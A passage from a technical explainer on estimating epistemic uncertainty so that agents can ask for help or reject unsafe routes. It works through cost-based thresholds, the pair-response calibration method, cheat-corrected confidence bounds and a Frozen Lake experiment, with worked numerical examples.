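The proposed rules themselves were a bigger problem than choosing among them. When Danesh and colleagues replaced the simulated test with the real one, results barely improved in most environments. When they instead replaced the proposed rules with those of the privileged method, results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, so comparing a single score with a threshold seems too simple for many tasks. The privileged rules also tended to work better with the raw observation than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Apparently, a network that has learned to act does not learn much usable information about when it will fail.

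The benchmark is slightly easier than its description suggests. To make the weaker novice realistic, the designer has to know the real novice's average score on the test tasks. The researchers also left out environments where they could not build a suitable weaker version.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Most of these systems use thresholds chosen by trial or by hand. If the score is a calibrated probability of harm, the costs determine the threshold directly. Let p be the probability of an accident if the agent acts alone, L the cost of an accident, c the cost of asking and h the probability that help prevents an accident that would otherwise happen. The expected costs are

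- acting alone: p · L
- asking: c + (1 − h) · p · L

Asking is cheaper when h · p · L > c, so the agent should ask when

p > c / (h · L).

Suppose an accident on the lake has a penalty of 100, asking has a penalty of 2, and help prevents 80% of accidents. The risk threshold for asking is then 2 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.025. Entering a lane has a 25% risk, ten times the threshold. The expected penalty is 25 for entering without asking and 2 + 0.2 × 25 = 7 for asking first. If the shore path adds a penalty of 5 to the journey, taking it without asking is better than either, but if it adds 10, the agent should ask.

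The threshold for requesting help also depends on how effective the help is. With an inexperienced operator who prevents only 20% of accidents, the threshold rises to 0.1, since many requests would achieve nothing. This is the reason to predict how useful an intervention will be, as Jiang and colleagues do, instead of only how badly the robot is doing.

The risk that a robot compares with the threshold should cover all the steps that one answer would settle. A robot that faces a 1% risk at each step never reaches the 2.5% threshold at any single step, but its total risk over 20 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. The robot should therefore ask at the start if one question could settle the whole route.

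The formula requires a probability of harm, which ensemble variance does not provide, so the designer can use measured error rates instead. In the gridworld with the unfamiliar obstacle, the basic alarm prevented accidents in 4.16 − 0.39 = 3.77% of cases and raised false alarms in 11.5%. Counting one alarm for each accident prevented, there were 15.3 alarms and 3.77 prevented accidents per 100 cases. The system is worth using if an accident is more than about four times as bad as an alarm.

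That calculation assumes that every map contains an unfamiliar obstacle. If only one map in 100 did and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the alarm would prevent 0.0377 accidents per 100 cases and still raise about 11.5 alarms. To justify this many alarms, an accident would have to be about 300 times as bad as an alarm, which is easily true of a collision with a pedestrian.

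## Predicting pairs of expert responses

In 2024, Johnson and colleagues trained a model to predict two independent expert responses to the same situation, letting it see the first response when predicting the second. If seeing the first response improves the prediction, the model lacked information that the experts had. Similarly, a student in an exam gains from looking at a neighbour's paper only when unsure of the answer. Johnson and colleagues call this use of the first response cheating, and the amount of cheating measures the model's epistemic uncertainty.

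*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts from X-rays that some patients have a 50% chance of needing a cast. Their scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases. With two, the ambiguous scans produce yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while the clear ones produce only yes-yes and no-no.

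In the lake example, each pair of responses comes from two experts who see the same lake, with the weak ice in the same lane. If the first expert takes lane 1, that lane must be safe, so the probability that the second expert takes it rises from 0.2 to 0.267. If the first expert takes the shore path, that choice gives no information about the ice, and every route keeps its probability of 0.2. On the harmless lake, where all the ice is sound, the first expert's route never changes the prediction for the second. A method can therefore distinguish the two lakes from pairs of responses, which is impossible with one response per situation.

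### Second-order calibration

First-order calibration requires a prediction to match the average of the true probabilities over all the situations that the model treats alike. Second-order calibration also requires the model to report how much the true probabilities vary within that group. Formally, a prediction p̂ and a matrix Σ̂ are second-order calibrated if there is a grouping function Φ for which

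p̂(y | x) = E[p(y | X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x)]

Σ̂(y, y′ | x) = Cov[p(y | X), p(y′ | X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x)].

Here p is the true response distribution, X is a random situation from the same group as x, and y and y′ are any two responses. When y = y′, the covariance is the variance of that response's true probability, and the square root of this variance is the typical distance between the prediction and the truth.

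For a lane on the lake, the variance is 0.0133 and the standard deviation is 0.115. The covariance between two different lanes is −0.0044, because if lane 1 is safe, the weak ice is more likely to be in lane 2. The shore path's variance and covariances are all zero, since experts take it with probability 0.2 wherever the weak ice is.

A model cannot measure this matrix directly, because the data contain responses and never the true probabilities. The variance of the responses themselves does not help either. For a yes-or-no response it is always p̂(1 − p̂), whatever the mixture of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But a model of pairs provides another quantity, the pair covariance:

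C(y, y′ | x) = p̂(y, y′ | x) − p̂₁(y | x) · p̂₂(y′ | x)

The first term is the predicted probability that the first expert responds y and the second responds y′. The other two are the model's predictions for each expert separately. The pair covariance is zero if the model treats the two responses as independent.

### The pair theorem

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is first-order calibrated on pairs, its single-response prediction and its pair covariance are second-order calibrated. The proof is short. The experts respond independently given the full situation X, so the true probability of the pair is p(y | X) · p(y′ | X). Calibration on pairs means that the model predicts the average of this product over the group:

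p̂(y, y′ | x) = E[p(y | X) · p(y′ | X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x)]

Summing both sides over all values of y′ gives p̂₁(y | x) = E[p(y | X) | Φ(X) = Φ(x)], which is the first condition for second-order calibration. The same holds for p̂₂. Substituting these results into the pair covariance gives, with every average over the same group,

C(y, y′ | x) = E[p(y | X) · p(y′ | X)] − E[p(y | X)] · E[p(y′ | X)],

which is the definition of the covariance in the second condition. The argument also works in reverse. Adding the product of the two single predictions to the covariance recovers the pair prediction, so every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair model.

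The full situation includes everything the two experts share, whether or not the learner can observe it. Suppose a designer mistakenly pairs experts from different lakes that look alike. Both experts then take lane 1 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, instead of the 5.3% for experts on the same lake. The pair covariance is zero, so the estimate no longer reflects the hazard.

The theorem is consistent with the proof by Bengs and colleagues that no loss function rewards a learner for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully, because their proof covers losses that score one response at a time. A loss on pairs can distinguish a learner that assigns all its probability to a fair coin from one that splits its probability equally between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, since the first predicts two heads in 25% of pairs and the second in 50%. The pair model also gives only the mean and covariance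 of the true probabilities, whereas the learners in that proof report the whole distribution.

### Training on pairs

The training data are triples (x, y₁, y₂), each consisting of the learner's view of a situation and two expert responses. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, the average of

−log p̂(y₁, y₂ | x).

The expected loss is lowest when the predicted pair probabilities equal the true frequencies, so lowering the loss tends to improve calibration on pairs but does not guarantee it. Calibration also requires a large enough network and enough data.

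For responses that consist of many steps, such as routes or sentences, the model splits the prediction into two factors:

p̂(y₁, y₂ | x) = p̂(y₁ | x) · p̂(y₂ | y₁, x)

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn both factors without changes to its design. The designer joins the situation and the two responses into one sequence, and the network predicts the responses step by step. Johnson and colleagues got better results by padding each response to a fixed length, so that the second always began at the same position.

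The method requires the second expert only during training. At run time, the detector evaluates a proposed response twice, first as y₁ and then as y₂ given the same response as y₁. This takes less computation than running a large ensemble, and the detector doesn't have to generate a second response.

However, the incentive to use the clue can be weak. On the lake, a model that ignores the first route has a loss of 2.32 bits on the second. Using the first route perfectly lowers this loss by only 0.016 bits per pair, to about 2.31, so a network may need many pairs to learn to use it reliably.

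For classification into K categories, the model can output a K × K table of pair probabilities. A calibrated table is symmetric because neither expert has a special role. Johnson and colleagues' image classifier has 10 categories, so its last layer produces a 10 × 10 table of raw scores. To make the table symmetric, the classifier adds it to its transpose and then applies a single softmax to all 100 entries.

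A symmetric table can still be implausible. Suppose a model predicts heads-heads and tails-tails with probability 0.2 each and the two mixed results with probability 0.3 each. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss but only 0.4 after a head. No mixture of coins with independent tosses behaves like this, because the implied variance would be negative, at 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05.

The eigenvalues of the table reveal such errors. Let P be the table and p the vector of true probabilities. If the model is calibrated, P is the average of ppᵀ over the group. For any vector v, vᵀPv is then the average of (v · p)², which cannot be negative, so P has no negative eigenvalues. The table in the coin example has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.1. Johnson and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, so they added a penalty to the loss, equal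 to 10 times the sum of the squared negative eigenvalues. The penalty is zero for a calibrated model, so it does not push the model away from correct predictions.

Yes-or-no responses allow a simpler design. The network outputs the probability μ of a "yes" and the correlation ρ between the two responses, both restricted to the range 0 to 1. These two numbers determine the whole table, which then has no negative eigenvalues. For long sequences, the table is too large to write out, and Johnson and colleagues enforced neither symmetry nor the condition on the eigenvalues.

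### Cheat-corrected variance

To judge one response y, a detector needs only one diagonal entry of the pair covariance. Johnson and colleagues call it the cheat-corrected variance:

V(y | x) = p̂(y | x) · (p̂(y | y, x) − p̂(y | x))

The term p̂(y | y, x) is the probability that the second expert responds y given that the first did. If the model is calibrated, V(y | x) equals the average squared difference between the prediction and the true probability.

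A model might be unable to distinguish between two equally common coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. The table compares the correct pair predictions for this model with those for a fair coin.

| | Fair coin | Coins of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two heads | 0.25 | (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.41 |
| Heads after a head | 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 |
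| Cheat-corrected variance | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 |

The variance of 0.16 equals the grouping loss for these coins, and the remaining 0.09 of the total variance is aleatoric. Unlike an epinet, the pair model learns the 0.82 from how often two tosses of the same coin match.

It does so without a description of the coins. Unlike a Bayesian model that lists its hazards in advance, it would also register a falling branch on the lake, provided both experts knew about the branch and changed their routes because of it.

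For a lane on the lake, V = 0.2 × (0.267 − 0.2) = 0.0133, and for the shore path it is zero. Dividing the two probabilities instead of subtracting them gives the cheat-corrected confidence, which is more useful when there are many possible responses, each with a very small probability.

### An interval for the true probability

The variance leads to a confidence interval through Chebyshev's inequality. Within a group of situations, the squared distance between p(y | X) and p̂(y | x) has an average of V. It therefore cannot reach V/β in more than a share β of the situations, because the average would then exceed V. In at least a share 1 − β of them,

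|p(y | X) − p̂(y | x)| < √(V / β)

when V is above zero. When V is zero, the prediction is exactly right except in a negligible share of cases.

Suppose the model predicts 50% heads for a group of coins with a variance of 0.0005, and β is 0.05. The half-width of the interval is √0.01 = 0.1, so at least 95% of these coins have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%. For the biased coins, which have a variance of 0.16, the half-width would be 1.79, so the interval would cover every probability from 0 to 1.

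The interval can therefore confirm that a prediction is accurate, but it gives little information about the true probability when the prediction is poor. It is still enough to show that the shore path on the lake is safe, because the variance there is zero, so the true probability must be 0.2 and experts do use the path. For a lane, the half-width is 0.52 and the interval includes zero, the value at which the lane is unsafe.

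If only the lower limit matters, a one-sided version of the inequality, Cantelli's, does slightly better. In at least a share 1 − β of the situations, the true probability is above

p̂(y | x) − √(V · (1/β − 1)).

With a prediction of 0.5, a variance of 0.01 and β = 0.2, this gives a lower limit of 0.30, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.28.

The share 1 − β describes the population of situations for which the model gives the same output. It is not the probability that the interval is right for one particular lake. There, the expert's probability of taking lane 1 is either 0 or 0.267, and the interval either contains it or doesn't. If a detector uses the model's output to choose which cases to act on, for example by keeping only routes with a low variance, the guarantee still holds for the cases it keeps. The guarantee can fail if the choice depends on information that the model lacks.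 Suppose β = 0.4, so that the interval for lane 1 runs from 0.02 to 0.38. This interval misses the true value only when lane 1 is unsafe, which happens in a quarter of episodes, well within the permitted 40%. But if an agent used the model only for lakes where someone had already fallen through lane 1, the interval would be wrong every time.

### Correcting an imperfect model

The interval so far assumes that the pair model is perfectly calibrated, but no real network is. Johnson and colleagues' Algorithm 1 therefore measures an imperfect model's errors on held-out pairs and widens the intervals to match. It applies to yes-or-no responses, coded as 1 and 0. For routes, the question could be whether the expert takes lane 1.

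1. For each of N held-out triples, compute the model's probability p̂ of a "yes" and its reported variance. If the variance is below a small floor ε, use ε instead. Call the result v.
2. Compute the score s = (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) / v.
3. Average the scores and add a margin for sampling error. The result, γ, is at least as large as the true average with probability 1 − α.
4. For a new situation, report the interval p̂ ± √(γ · v / β).

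The second step uses the second response. The two responses are independent given the full situation, so the product (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) has an expected value of (p − p̂)², the squared error of the prediction. The squared deviation of a single response would have an expected value of (p − p̂)² + p(1 − p), which mixes the model's error with the experts' own variation. The average score is therefore the average ratio of the actual squared error to the reported variance. A ratio above 1 means the model is overconfident.

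Suppose a model predicts 50% heads for the two biased coins but estimates a variance of only 0.04. The product of its errors on two tosses is 0.25 when the tosses match, which happens 82% of the time, and −0.25 when they differ. The product averages 0.25 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.16, and dividing by 0.04 gives a ratio of 4. With plenty of held-out pairs, γ is close to 4 and the interval doubles in width, as if the model had estimated a variance of 0.16.

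This guarantee does not require a calibrated model or any assumption about how the experts respond. Barber's limit on such intervals does not apply because it concerns data with one response per input. Two responses to the same input match half the time if a separate coin toss decides each one, but they always match if the input has one fixed response.

This approach requires a large number of held-out pairs. The simplest margin for sampling error, from Hoeffding's inequality, is (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1/α) / N), which is 6.1 for a million pairs, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.0004. Even for a model whose variance estimates were correct, γ would be about 7 instead of 1, and the intervals would be 2.7 times as wide as they need to be. Johnson and colleagues obtained considerably tighter limits with a newer method based on betting strategies.

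The floor ε also has to be chosen carefully. Setting it to 0.000001 made γ so large that the intervals became very pessimistic. At ε = 0.25, the largest variance a probability can have, the intervals all had the same width and the model's own estimates no longer had any effect.

The corrected interval also has a weaker guarantee than the ideal one. It holds for a share 1 − β of all situations overall, but is no longer guaranteed to do so within each group that the model distinguishes. The intervals could be too wide in open corridors and too narrow at blind corners while still meeting the overall target. Johnson and colleagues suggest sorting the model's outputs into a limited number of bins and correcting each bin separately, which requires enough held-out pairs in each.

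### More than two responses

Pairs of responses determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. On the lake, an expert's probability of taking lane 1 is 0 in a quarter of episodes and 0.267 in the rest. On a hypothetical second lake, it could be 0.085 in half of the episodes and 0.315 in the other half. Both distributions have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.0133, so a pair model gives the same results for this lane, even though experts rule it out in a quarter of episodes on the first lake and never on the second. Three responses would distinguish the lakes, since three experts would all choose lane 1 in 1.42% of episodes on the first and 1.60% on the second.

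Johnson and colleagues conjectured that k responses per situation identify only the first k moments of the true probabilities, meaning the averages of their first k powers. Ahdritz and colleagues developed the theory for larger k by defining kth-order calibration, which is ordinary calibration for k = 1 and corresponds to the pair method for k = 2. They proved that it gives good estimates of the first k moments and that, as k grows, it approaches knowledge of the full distribution at a rate of 1/√k.

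Two responses are enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if both are measured by squared error. Separating them accurately in bits, the unit used for the 0.33 bits of epistemic uncertainty on the lake, generally takes more responses. Larger sets of responses require much more data. In one procedure that Ahdritz and colleagues propose, the amount needed grows with the number of possible responses raised to the power k, where k is the number of responses in each set. With five routes, that factor is 25 for pairs and 3,125 for sets of five.

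### Earlier methods with similar ideas

Three earlier lines of work each contain part of the pair method. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses the most similar arithmetic. It proposes predicting epistemic uncertainty directly, because ensembles can assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions when all their members fail in the same way. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. A second network learns to predict the model's error from held-out cases, and the method subtracts an estimate of the aleatoric part from that prediction.

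If each input has several independent outcomes, their spread provides that estimate. With two outcomes, the estimate is half their squared difference. For the biased coins, the squared error of predicting 0.5 is always 0.25. Two tosses of the same coin differ 18% of the time, which gives an aleatoric part of 0.09, and subtracting this from 0.25 again gives 0.16. But this method estimates the squared error and the aleatoric part separately, so errors in either affect the result. Its use of repeated outcomes applies to numerical predictions with squared error. The pair model obtains both quantities from one prediction and also works for routes and sentences.

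When repeated outcomes are unavailable, Lahlou and colleagues suggest using the whole predicted error as a cautious substitute for epistemic uncertainty. On the lake, this would not distinguish a lane from the shore path, because both predictions have an expected squared error of 0.16.

*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) also gives a network an answer as extra input. During training, the network learns to predict the correct answer y both from x alone and from x together with y. At run time, it makes a prediction from x, then predicts again with that first prediction as the extra input. The distance between the two predictions is the uncertainty score. If the first prediction is wrong, the combined input is unlike any in training, so the second prediction is likely to be erratic. Durasov and colleagues report results on a par with ensembles from only two passes through one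 network.

ZigZag takes the training label itself as its extra input, whereas the pair model takes a different expert's response. A ZigZag network can always copy the label, whether the coin is fair or biased, so it learns nothing about how often two tosses agree. Its score depends on how the network reacts to unfamiliar inputs and is not linked to calibration. With one label per situation, ZigZag could not distinguish the dangerous lake from the harmless one.

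The third line of work concerns joint prediction, in which a model predicts several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) showed that many decision problems require accurate joint predictions, not only accurate single ones. Osband and colleagues proved that a model with a small loss on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while a small joint loss ensures nearly optimal decisions. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for joint prediction, methods differed clearly when they had to predict outcomes for ten inputs at once.

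These papers use joint prediction mainly to evaluate trained models, usually on outcomes for different inputs. A good score means that the model would learn quickly from new data. Osband and colleagues train their epinets on single responses and rely on assumptions about how the data arise to get good joint predictions. The pair method instead trains the model to jointly predict two responses to the same situation. It can therefore detect an error that more data of the same kind would never correct, such as the lake learner's ignorance of the ice.

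## Flagging unsafe routes with the pair model

The detector scores an agent's proposed route by comparing the route's probability on its own with the probability the pair model assigns it when given the same route as the first expert's choice. Johnson and colleagues call giving the model its own proposed answer in this way self-cheating. If the probability rises a lot, experts might never take this route in the true situation, and the size of the rise sets an upper bound on how likely that is.

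### Cheat-corrected confidence

The cheat-corrected confidence of a route y in a situation x is the ratio of the two probabilities:

C(y | x) = p̂(y | x) / p̂(y | y, x)

If the model gives the route a probability of zero, C is zero by definition.

Let p be the probability that a fully informed expert takes the route. It depends on the hidden state, so it varies among the situations that the model treats alike. Let E stand for the average over those situations. A calibrated pair model gives the route a probability of E[p], and it gives a probability of E[p²] to both experts taking it. After self-cheating, the route's probability is therefore E[p²] / E[p], and

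C = E[p]² / E[p²].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the danger. For any two random quantities A and B, it states that E[AB]² ≤ E[A²] · E[B²]. Let A be p, and let B be 1 when p is above zero and 0 when p is zero. Multiplying p by B changes nothing, so AB = p. Since B² equals B, its average is the probability that p is above zero. This gives

E[p]² ≤ E[p²] · P(p > 0).

Dividing both sides by E[p²] shows that P(p > 0) is at least C, so

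P(p = 0) ≤ 1 − C.

The chance that the expert would never take the route is therefore at most 1 − C. Johnson and colleagues derive the same bound from Cantelli's inequality. They call a response with p = 0 a statistical hallucination, a term that covers both a language model's false statements and an agent's unsafe moves.

In the lake example, a lane has a probability of 0.2 alone and 0.267 after self-cheating, so C = 0.2 / 0.267 = 0.75. The bound is 25%, which equals the risk that the lane is unsafe. The shore path has a probability of 0.2 in both cases, so C = 1 and the bound is zero. With a limit of 5%, the detector rejects every lane and keeps the shore path, although all five routes have the same likelihood. On the harmless lake, every route has C = 1, so the detector raises no false alarms.

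The bound equals the true risk here because an expert's probability p of taking a lane is either 0 or a single fixed value, 0.267, which makes the two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality equal. If p also varies for other reasons, 1 − C overstates the risk.

The ratio C suits long routes better than the cheat-corrected variance does, because harmless details cancel out of it. Suppose experts pause before setting off in half of all episodes, whatever the state of the ice. Pausing and then taking lane 1 has a probability of 0.1 alone and 0.133 after self-cheating, so C is still 0.75, but the variance falls from 0.0133 to 0.0033. A long route contains many such details, which would push its variance towards zero whether or not it was safe.

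### Three decoding rules

A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into a single response. Johnson and colleagues give three rules that use C, each with a limit β on the acceptable risk:

- **Filtering:** draw one route by any method, and decline to act if 1 − C is above β.
- **Rejection sampling:** keep drawing routes from the model until one has 1 − C below β.
- **Top-1 search:** among the routes with 1 − C below β, take the one with the highest probability, and decline to act if there are none.

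The rules differ in how often they produce a route and in what they do when no route is acceptable. The table shows each rule applied to the lake with a 5% limit.

| Rule | Lake with a shore path | Lake without a shore path |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Takes the shore path in 20% of episodes and declines in the rest | Always declines |
| Rejection sampling | Takes the shore path, after five draws on average | Never stops drawing |
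| Top-1 search | Takes the shore path | Always declines |

If the pair model is calibrated, at most a share β of the routes the agent takes are ones the expert would never take. The actual limit is often lower, because it equals one minus the average C of all the routes the agent takes. If half of them have C = 1 and the other half have C = 0.96, the expert would never take at most 2% of them. Designers can generate candidate routes however they like, but, as with the confidence intervals, the choice among them must not use information that the model lacks.

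The choice between filtering and rejection sampling matters more when the model is imperfect. A crossing has many variants, with pauses or small detours, and estimation errors may let one variant in a hundred through. On the lake without a shore path, filtering would then send the agent across the ice in 1% of episodes. Rejection sampling would keep drawing until an error let a crossing through, so the agent would cross every time and meet weak ice in a quarter of episodes. Capping the number of draws would reduce this danger.

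### The Frozen Lake experiment

Johnson and colleagues tested rejection sampling and top-1 search on their own version of Frozen Lake. The unsafe patch can again be any of nine lake squares, which are surrounded by a border of solid ground. The rewards are consistent with a 5 × 5 grid that has the start and the goal in the middle of opposite sides. Reaching the goal adds 40 to the reward. Each step subtracts 3 on the border, 5 on the eight outer lake squares and 10 on the central one. Walking straight across the lake gives 40 − 5 − 10 − 5 = 20 and walking around it gives 40 − 7 × 3 = 19, so crossing is only slightly better.

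The simulated experts choose routes at random but favour those with higher rewards. They never step on the unsafe square, so the training data contain no unsafe moves. Each training example has a map and two expert routes, with the unsafe square in the same place for both. The map marks the unsafe square in half of the examples and shows a question mark on every lake square in the other half.

The researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to predict both routes, each written as a sequence of up to 16 positions and moves. Training ran for 50,000 steps with 512 examples per step. They then applied both decoding rules with a 5% limit. For top-1 search, they drew 6,400 routes and took the most probable one within the limit.

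When the map marked the unsafe square, the accepted routes resembled the experts' routes, and the most probable one crossed the lake. When the map hid the square, both rules rejected the routes across the lake and kept those along the border. The agent therefore gave up the shortcut only when it lacked the information to use it safely. The detector also rejected a few safe routes when the square was visible, which a perfectly calibrated model would not have done.

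A 5% limit is an undemanding test here because the network only had to distinguish zero risk from risks of 11% or more. A route that cuts one corner of the lake uses one of the nine lake squares, so its risk is 1/9, or 11%. A straight crossing uses three, so it is unsafe for a third of the possible positions.

The evidence consists of illustrated routes with their confidence scores. The paper does not count accidents, unsafe routes accepted or safe routes rejected, and it tests no other detector on this task. Johnson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that a network can learn to use the clue in the first route, but it gives no error rate that a designer could rely on.

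The researchers applied the limit to |1 − C| instead of 1 − C because a model that is not perfectly calibrated can produce values of C above 1. They had seen this in another experiment, in which a smaller transformer answered questions about the digits of π. The model usually gave the 236th digit correctly as eight, but once it falsely answered that the digit's name has eight letters. This answer had a low probability on its own and a far lower one after self-cheating, which made C about 15,000. A rule that rejected only large values of 1 − C would have accepted it. The two limits are identical for a calibrated model.

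### Small risks and repeated crossings

Suppose that the lake has forty lanes, one of them unsafe, and that experts still take the shore path with probability 0.2. Each lane now has a probability of 0.02 alone and 0.8 / 39 ≈ 0.0205 after self-cheating. C is 0.975 and the bound is 2.5%, so every lane passes the 5% limit. The bound is correct, since only one lane in forty is unsafe. But if the agent makes twenty such crossings on different lakes, the chance of at least one accident is

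1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40.

To keep the total risk over twenty crossings below 5%, the designer would need a limit of about 0.25% per crossing. The limit also has to account for how severe an accident would be, and 5% is far too high for a hazard that can kill someone.

A stricter limit requires more accurate probabilities. On the lake with four lanes, self-cheating raises a lane's probability by a third. With forty lanes it raises it by only 2.6%, so an error of that size in either probability could hide the hazard completely. An error in the other direction could make the shore path look dangerous.

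Held-out pairs can reveal such errors. Among pairs with the same model output, let a be the share in which the first expert takes the route and b the share in which both experts do. The correct confidence is then a² / b. For example, if the first expert takes lane 1 in 2,000 of 10,000 such pairs and both take it in 533, the correct confidence is 0.04 / 0.0533 = 0.75. A model that reports 0.97 for this lane is badly overconfident.

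*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version of this check for yes-or-no responses. Few situations produce exactly the same output, so the method adds a little random noise to the model's predicted probability and variance. The correct values of a and b then change smoothly with the output, so the method can estimate them by fitting polynomials to the held-out pairs. Replacing the model's figures with these estimates corrects its probability and variance, and therefore C.

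The method makes no assumptions about how the experts respond. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many pairs. Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in this setting. The guarantee applies to the model with the noise added and limits the average error, so the estimate for a particular route can still be wrong.

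Estimating small risks takes many pairs. On the lake with forty lanes, two experts both take lane 1 in only 0.041% of episodes. Estimating that share to within about 1% of its value takes around 24 million pairs. If the designer knows that the lanes are interchangeable and counts them together, about 600,000 pairs are enough.

### Safe routes with low confidence

A low value of C does not always mean that a route is unsafe. Suppose that a warehouse has a side passage, and that experts take it with probability 0.9 when the main corridor is busy and 0.1 when it is quiet. Both cases are equally common, and the learner cannot see the corridor. Then E[p] = 0.5 and E[p²] = (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, so

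C = 0.25 / 0.41 ≈ 0.61.

The bound is 39%, so a 5% limit rejects the passage, although experts use it in both cases. The bound is valid, since the true figure is 0%, but it is far too cautious. Johnson and colleagues expect such overcautious bounds in problems more complex than simple tests, where many things besides safety affect how often experts give a particular response.

Two responses per situation are not enough to determine whether the passage is safe. The pairs would have the same distribution if experts never took the passage in 39% of situations and took it with probability 0.82 in the rest. A third response per situation, as in the larger sets that Ahdritz and colleagues studied, would rule out this particular alternative.

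Even three responses would improve the bound only from 39% to 32%. The first three moments of p are also consistent with a passage that experts never take in 32% of situations, always take in another 32%, and take half the time in the remaining 36%. To tell a forbidden route from an unpopular one, a detector needs larger sets of responses or other information about the hazard.

How much harmless variation a limit tolerates follows from another way of writing C:

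C = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of p / mean of p)²)

A 5% limit requires C to be at least 0.95, so the standard deviation can be at most 23% of the mean. If experts took the shore path with probability 0.1 on half of the lakes and 0.3 on the other half, the path's C would be 0.8. The detector would then reject the only route that is always safe, leaving the agent with no accepted route. In Frozen Lake, too, the experts' preference for the border can depend on which square is unsafe. The network's scores stayed within the limit for the routes that the detector accepted.

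If a careless expert takes the unsafe lane once in a thousand episodes, p is never exactly zero, so a bound on the chance that p = 0 no longer measures the danger. The score barely changes, with C = 0.752 for each of the four lanes, so the detector still rejects them. Cantelli's inequality also covers routes that experts take very rarely. When C = 0.95, the expert's probability is below a tenth of its average in at most 6.1% of situations, compared with at most 5% where it is zero.

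### Whole routes and single steps

The score for a whole route is the product of one ratio for each step. If y consists of the steps y₁ to yₙ, then

C(y | x) = ∏ₜ p̂(yₜ | earlier steps, x) / p̂(yₜ | earlier steps, y, x).

For the denominator, the model is given the complete route as the first expert's choice. In lane 1, the step onto the ice contributes 0.2 / 0.267 = 0.75. Every later step contributes 1, because experts who enter a lane always continue along it. The product is 0.75, and the individual ratios show that the step onto the ice brings it below 1.

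The π experiment shows the same pattern in sentences. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit, and one of its guesses was "That's spelled S E V E N". Self-cheating hardly changed the probability of the opening words, which are a matter of style, but it raised the probability of the letters that spell the digit. C for the whole sentence was 0.094, close to the one-in-ten chance of guessing a digit. A guess that the digit was even had a C of 0.53, close to one half.

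Because of self-delusion, a detector that scores only the current step would stop flagging the route once the agent was on the ice. The detector should therefore score the route before the agent sets out, or keep multiplying the ratios so that the score stays at 0.75 until the agent is off the ice.

Not raising a flag would be justified if an expert had chosen the earlier steps. Shao and colleagues train learners to use the history of a run to infer what the expert could see. If a person drives a robot onto lane 2 and then hands over control, the robot can reasonably infer that lane 2 is safe. A monitor that uses history this way needs a record of who chose each step.

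Scoring steps separately can also miss risk that builds up along a route. Suppose a route passes ten junctions, each with 25 corridors that look equally good, one of which is unsafe. The location of the unsafe corridor at each junction is independent of the others. Each step has C = 0.96 and passes a 5% limit, but the whole route has C = 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.665, which matches the true risk of 33.5%.

Harmless variation builds up in the same way. If the experts' preferences alone lower C to 0.98 at each of ten junctions, a safe route ends up at 0.82, and the detector rejects it. Scoring the route in shorter sections does not remove these false alarms, because each section then needs a stricter limit to keep the total risk the same. With ten sections and a total risk of 5%, the limit is about 0.5% per section, so a section with C = 0.98 still fails.

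Scoring a whole route also requires the agent to know the route in advance. In Frozen Lake every move succeeds, so the agent can choose a complete route and follow it. On slippery ice or among moving people, the agent has to revise its route along the way and score the new one from its current position. A new score from the middle of a lane is also affected by the self-delusion. The agent should therefore rescore at places that are safe whatever the hidden state, such as the shore, and score the whole stretch to the next such place before moving on.

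## The pair method measured against standard methods

Johnson and colleagues tested only the pair model on Frozen Lake, but they compared it with standard methods on three other tasks: a one-dimensional curve, photographs with many human labels, and short sentences about the digits of π. None of these tasks involves navigation, but each requires a method to separate natural variation in the responses from the model's own errors, as a detector must on Frozen Lake.

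### A curve that is hard to fit

In the first task, the input is a single number x and the response is yes or no. The probability of a "yes" combines two waves. One is slow everywhere, while the other completes a cycle about every 0.05 units near x = 0 and only every 0.8 units further out. The training data contain 25,000 values of x, mostly close to zero, with two responses each. The standard methods received the two responses as separate examples, so all the methods learned from the same data.

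A model that predicts only the average of the fast wave has a typical error of about 0.21, or a squared error of 0.043. A good uncertainty estimate would therefore give a variance of about 0.043 for inputs near zero. An ensemble of eight networks and a Gaussian process both estimated little uncertainty there, although neither fitted the wave.

The Gaussian process's kernel had a length scale of 0.15, which is too long for the fast wave. Johnson and colleagues chose this value to make the failure clear. A length scale of 0.05 fitted the data better, so a careful designer might have avoided much of the problem, but that would be harder with real data, where the true curve is unknown.

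The evidential network's estimated uncertainty remained high around x = 2, where the network fitted well. The researchers tried different strengths for its penalty, but none let it identify the region it fitted badly.

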